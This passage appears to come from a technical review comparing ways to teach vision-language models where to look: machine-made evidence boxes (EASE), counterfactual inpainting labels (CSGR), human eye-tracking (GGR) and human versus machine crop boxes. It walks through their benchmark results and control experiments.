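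| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 73.4 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 80.9 |

EASE scored higher than DAPO on every benchmark with every model, 33 comparisons in all. Hu and colleagues give no error margins, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance. Gains were small, 0.5 to 1.3 points, on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present. According to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), earlier research found no causal link between grounding objectives and fewer hallucinated objects. On HallusionBench, a harder hallucination test, EASE gained 1.2 to 4.2 points.

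### Machine-made boxes and a random-box control

People drew few, if any, of the boxes that EASE uses. GPT-4.1-mini takes a question and its answer and lists the objects a person would inspect to verify the answer. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from descriptions, and a Qwen model then locate each object. Finally, a Gemini model rejects boxes that do not support the answer. Hu and colleagues ran the same final check on evidence boxes that came with existing datasets. They produced about 128,000 labeled examples, which cost about $48 in fees to outside model providers.

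Three students then checked 1,000 examples. They judged 95.3% of the boxes valid and found the boxes were enough to verify the answer in 97.8% of the examples. The boxes therefore appear to be close to what people consider evidence, but the experiment does not show whether highlights drawn by people would work better or worse.

Hu and colleagues also ran the control that had shown HINT's gains did not depend on human highlights. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on randomly placed boxes of the right size, and on boxes moved completely off the evidence. The table gives average scores on three of the 11 benchmarks.

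| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| DAPO, no highlights | 79.6 |
| EASE | 81.8 |
| EASE, boxes shifted slightly in half the examples | 81.2 |
| EASE, random boxes | 76.2 |
| EASE, boxes moved off the evidence | 76.3 |
| EASE, correct boxes, wrong responses included | 78.4 |
| EASE, correct boxes with hard edges | 79.3 |
| EASE, correct boxes, applied to the last layer | 78.1 |

Random boxes lowered the score by 3.4 points compared with DAPO, so the gain is not a general effect of adding an attention loss. Ying and colleagues found the same pattern for VisFIS. A stricter control would give each image the boxes from another image.

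The versions in the last three rows used the same correct boxes as EASE but all scored below DAPO, so the method depends heavily on how it applies the boxes. Hu and colleagues used V* Bench and POPE, which are part of the main evaluation, to compare settings for the attention loss, so some of EASE's advantage may come from settings that happen to suit these tests.

### Does the EASE model rely on the evidence?

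*Seeing but Not Believing* and work on UpDn had already shown that higher attention on the right region may not change the answer. Hu and colleagues therefore masked parts of the image in 1,000 held-out examples and measured accuracy.

| Input | DAPO | EASE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete image | 79.0% | 82.3% |
| Evidence masked | 19.6% | 10.9% |
| Another region of the same size and shape masked | 73.4% | 76.1% |
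| Question only | 12.8% | 12.5% |

With the evidence masked, the DAPO model still scored 7 points higher than without any image, so it got some answers from the surroundings. The EASE model scored slightly lower than without an image. It seems to have stopped using the surroundings as a substitute for the evidence, which is the goal of the uncertainty and invariance objectives. EASE never trains on masked images, so this test is less circular than the masked-image scores for VisFIS, but the test boxes do come from the same kind of pipeline as the training boxes.

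The supervised layer accounts for only part of EASE's reliance on the evidence. When Hu and colleagues blocked attention to the evidence in that layer alone, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 74.4%, a far smaller drop than masking the pixels caused. Information about the evidence can still reach the answer through other layers.

EASE also doesn't correct mistakes the model makes after finding the evidence. In one failure, the model attended to two gray boxes but judged their sizes by the blue squares around them. In another, it found the right parts of a geometry diagram and then applied the wrong rule about angles.

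### Labeling what changes a model's answer

A different way to define the important region is to change it and see whether a model changes its answer. Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, call such regions model-causal evidence. Their method, CSGR (Counterfactual Search for Grounding Regions), finds them as follows:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into objects, seven on average.
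2. For each object, a judge (a large VLM) suggests what could replace it so that the correct answer would become false. An image generator then paints the replacement in, which is called inpainting.
3. The judge answers the question about each altered image several times. The method records how often it gives the original correct answer.
4. The object whose replacement lowers this rate most joins the label. The method then repeats the search with that object already replaced, until no further replacement lowers the rate by more than a set threshold.
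5. A second judge goes through the same search, and the final label is the area that both judges selected. Replacing this area must still lower both judges' rates.

In the fruit stall example, suppose a judge answers "yellow" in all ten attempts. When the generator replaces the bananas with green ones, the judge answers "yellow" only twice, but when it replaces the crate or the awning, the judge still answers "yellow" nine or ten times. The search adds the bananas to the label with a drop of 0.8. The next round starts with the rate of "yellow" answers at 0.2, and the search ends if no other object lowers it noticeably.

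Like leave-one-out scores, the search can miss redundant evidence, because it selects nothing if no single replacement changes the answer. Partly for this reason, CSGR labeled only 2,019 of 5,000 NaturalBench examples, about 40%. It also requires agreement between two judges, Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion. In a test on 100 examples, coverage rose from 45 with these two judges to 71 with a majority vote among five.

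### The same labels in three kinds of training

Jojic and colleagues trained models on CSGR labels and, for comparison, on three other sets of machine-made labels. These came from Molmo2, which is trained to point at objects; Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters; and Visual CoT, which crops images before answering. They trained the baseline on answers alone.

Their first training method, attention steering, adds a squared difference to the answer loss:

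L = L_answer + λ Σ_j (A_j − M_j)²

A_j is the last layer's attention from the answer to visual token j, and M_j is 1 inside the labeled region and 0 outside. Since attention weights sum to at most 1, this loss cannot reach zero for a region of several tokens. For a ten-token region, the lowest possible loss is 10 · 0.9² = 8.1, when each token gets 0.1. Attention that misses the region entirely gives a loss of just over 10.

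The table shows how many percentage points each set of labels changed the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The models trained on NaturalBench examples, so only the first column tests them on similar data. The last column shows how much the labels overlap with regions that people marked in 50 images, measured as shared area divided by total area.

| Labels | NaturalBench | MMVP | POPE | BLINK | Overlap with human masks |
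|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSGR | +3.47 | +0.34 | +0.38 | +2.50 | 0.74 |
| Molmo2 | +0.69 | −0.33 | −0.36 | +0.84 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | −1.31 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −1.66 | 0.38 |
| Visual CoT | −1.49 | −0.66 | −0.55 | −2.50 | 0.20 |

CSGR was the only source that helped on all four benchmarks. Its gains on NaturalBench and BLINK were clearly larger than the variation among the three training runs, but its gains on MMVP and POPE were about as large as that variation.

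The second method, latent visual reasoning, has the model produce a series of internal vectors before it answers. Training penalizes the squared distance between these vectors and the visual tokens of the labeled region, so the model learns to reproduce the evidence internally. CSGR labels added 0.12 to 0.78 points, while the Visual CoT and Qwen labels each lowered NaturalBench accuracy by almost 4 points.

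Visual CoT training, the third method, teaches the model to write a box's coordinates and then answer from the full image and a crop of that box. During training, the crop comes from the label, regardless of which box the model would have chosen. CSGR labels raised accuracy by 0.22 to 1.55 points. On NaturalBench, they added 1.14 points, about the same as the 1.03 points from Molmo2's labels.

That near tie may reflect the format of the labels. Visual CoT training requires boxes, so Jojic and colleagues converted CSGR's exact outlines into boxes for it. In attention steering, CSGR kept its outlines while the other labels were boxes. Some of CSGR's large advantage in attention steering may therefore come from the precise shape of its labels rather than from how it chooses objects. Giving every source the same format would separate these explanations.

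CSGR's advantage may also have little to do with changing a judge's answer. In the table, the labels that overlap most with human masks also improve accuracy most, so CSGR could be working because it is the best automatic imitation of a human highlight. Jojic and colleagues did not train a model on human labels for comparison, because they do not intend CSGR to reproduce human judgments. The 50 images are also a favorable sample, since they include only those for which every version of CSGR found a label.

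When human and model-causal labels differ, the CSGR label can be hard to justify. For a question about whether a car casts a shadow, CSGR marked the car but not the shadow. For a question about how many people were in a scene, it marked the background because the generator could add people there and change the count. A model trained on such labels could learn to look at the background instead of the people it needs to count.

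The CSGR labels also helped a model that had not produced them. Gemma 3, a VLM from a different family than the judges, reached 77.8% on NaturalBench when trained with CSGR labels, compared with 74.3% when trained on answers alone. On SeedBench, Qwen3-VL reached 84.3% with CSGR labels, 82.8% with Molmo2 labels and 81.6% with neither.

### Eye movements as a guide

People also reveal which parts of an image they use by where they look. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 58 people in 7,109 trials, as they answered questions about charts, counted objects, and searched for details in crowded images. Many of the fixations (places where the eyes rest briefly) mark something other than evidence, such as a distractor the person checked and rejected.

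When Sarch and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL directly on raw fixation coordinates, combined with what the participants said aloud, its average accuracy fell from 55.5% to 50.2%. For their other gaze-based versions, they gave a 122-billion-parameter VLM the image, the question and the list of fixations, and had it write reasoning in which each step includes the coordinates of the region it describes. They removed examples with wrong answers or contradictions, then trained the smaller Qwen3-VL to write the same kind of reasoning from the image and question alone. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and the right format, without using gaze.

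The instructions to the large model determined how closely the reasoning followed the gaze. In GGR (Gaze-Guided Reasoner), fixations are a loose guide, and the large model can ignore them or add other locations. The table compares GGR with stricter versions and with two shuffled controls, which use fixations from other examples. Accuracy is an average over six benchmarks.

| Reasoning used for training | Accuracy | Gaze alignment | Accuracy after RL | Gaze alignment after RL |
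|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 | | |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Gaze as a loose guide (GGR) | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| GGR with shuffled gaze | 63.4% | 0.68 | | |
| Selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 | | |

Gaze alignment measures, in bits, how well the coordinates in the model's reasoning predict where people looked. A score of 0 is no better than a uniform guess, and each additional bit means human fixations are, on average, twice as likely under the model's map. Using half of a person's fixations to predict the other half scores 1.97 bits.

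Most of the improvement over the original model came from the large model's reasoning. Training without gaze added 8.7 points, and gaze added another 1.1. The gain from gaze came mainly from the visual search benchmarks, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.9%. Accuracy on charts fell by half a point.

Requiring a reasoning step for every fixation made the model much worse, even though its coordinates matched human gaze best. It revisited the same places repeatedly and sometimes got stuck in a loop. Shuffling this version's fixations changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the location of the gaze had almost no effect on accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues found something similar for HINT.

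In the shuffled control for GGR itself, by contrast, accuracy with gaze from the wrong image was 63.4%, 0.8 points lower than without gaze and 1.9 points lower than with the right gaze. GGR's gain therefore seems to depend on matching gaze to the image. But the differences are small, and Sarch and colleagues report no error margin for the shuffled version. The shuffled version's gaze alignment of 0.68 bits suggests that the large model mostly ignored the wrong fixations, as it was instructed to do when fixations conflicted with the image.

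### What gaze leaves behind after reinforcement learning

After reinforcement learning, GGR and the version without gaze both had 68.8% accuracy, but the coordinates in their reasoning differed. Sarch and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol examine one randomly chosen coordinate from each response to 1,500 questions, along with the accompanying claim about that location.

| | No gaze | GGR |
|---|---|---|
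| Point on or near its target, before RL | 68.3% | 72.7% |
| Point on or near its target, after RL | 79.8% | 84.1% |
| Also with a claim that the image supports, before RL | 58.7% | 63.3% |
| Also with a claim that the image supports, after RL | 70.5% | 74.9% |

The advantage of 4 to 5 points remained after 400 steps of training that did not use gaze. Two people judged 100 of the responses on the combined measure and agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol on 84% and 86% of them. Compared with the original model, GGR divided tasks into steps more often, while the version without gaze did more checking of answers it had already reached.

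These figures show that GGR describes the image more accurately, but not that its answers depend on the places it cites. Sarch and colleagues did not mask those places or replace the coordinates to see whether the answers changed. They also did not train the shuffled versions further with reinforcement learning or measure how accurately those versions placed their points, so it is unclear whether the better grounding comes from human gaze or from something else about GGR's instructions, which put more emphasis on checking each coordinate against the image.

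### Human boxes against machine boxes

Min and colleagues compared human and machine labels for training a VLM that starts from a low-resolution image and can load sharp crops while it generates its response. They trained two versions with 3 billion parameters, one on boxes from the Visual CoT dataset, which they describe as human-annotated, and one on boxes that another VLM produced. Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 59.6% with the human boxes and 62.3% with the machine boxes.

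The machine boxes had an important advantage in this comparison. Each example had 1.8 machine boxes on average but only one human box, so the model trained on machine boxes learned to take several crops. This matters most for documents, where the answer may require a heading and a number far below it. On the six benchmarks that involve documents or other text, machine boxes were better by an average of 5.2 points. On the other six, which use photographs, the average difference was only 0.2 points, and human boxes were better by 3.6 points on a test of bird pictures.

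Some of these labels may also involve little human judgment. Jojic and colleagues note that many boxes in the Visual CoT data come from existing annotations, such as the output of text recognition software. These boxes can mark the number that answers a question without the heading that explains it. The result is evidence that several small regions can be better than one box, but it does little to show whether people or machines choose regions better.

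Crop location matters to this model. When Min and colleagues limited it to one crop, it scored 72.5% on questions about documents. Moving the crop to a random place lowered the score to 52.3%, slightly below that of the original VLM without crops. By contrast, two models that zoom in on images they already have in full lost almost no accuracy when Liu, Pan and colleagues gave them the wrong crops. A VLM seems to rely more on a highlighted region when it cannot get the information elsewhere. On Visual7W, where the relevant object is often large and visible at low resolution, placing the crop randomly lowered the first model's score by only 0.5 points.

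### Which gains depend on the labels?

The labels in these studies can mark different things for the same question. If the question is how many bananas are on a stall, EASE's boxes would surround the bananas, because a person would inspect them to check the answer. CSGR might mark an empty part of the counter, where the image generator could add more bananas. A gaze recording would include the bananas and probably also the limes that the viewer looked at and ruled out.

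| | EASE | CSGR | GGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the label marks | objects needed to verify the answer | regions that change a judge's answer when replaced | places where people looked |
| Source | models, with a human check of 1,000 examples | models | people, then a model that selects from their gaze |
| What training changes | attention in one layer | attention, internal vectors or crops | coordinates in the written reasoning |
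| Control with wrong labels | random and displaced boxes | none, only competing labels | gaze from other examples |
| Result of the control | worse than no labels | most competing labels worse than no labels | worse than no gaze, before RL |
| Test of reliance on the region | masked images | none | none |

EASE provides the strongest evidence that its gain comes from its labels. Random boxes removed the gain and lowered performance further, and masking the evidence hurt the trained model more than the baseline. The control covers only one model and three benchmarks, so the cause of the gains on the two other models is less certain.

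For GGR, the shuffled control supports a small effect of human gaze on accuracy, but the effect disappears after reinforcement learning. Most of the labels compared with CSGR's lowered accuracy, so adding a region loss is not enough to help. But those labels differ from CSGR's in shape as well as location. Training on CSGR outlines moved elsewhere in the same image would preserve their shape and size, and so show how much of the 3.47-point gain depends on marking the right region.
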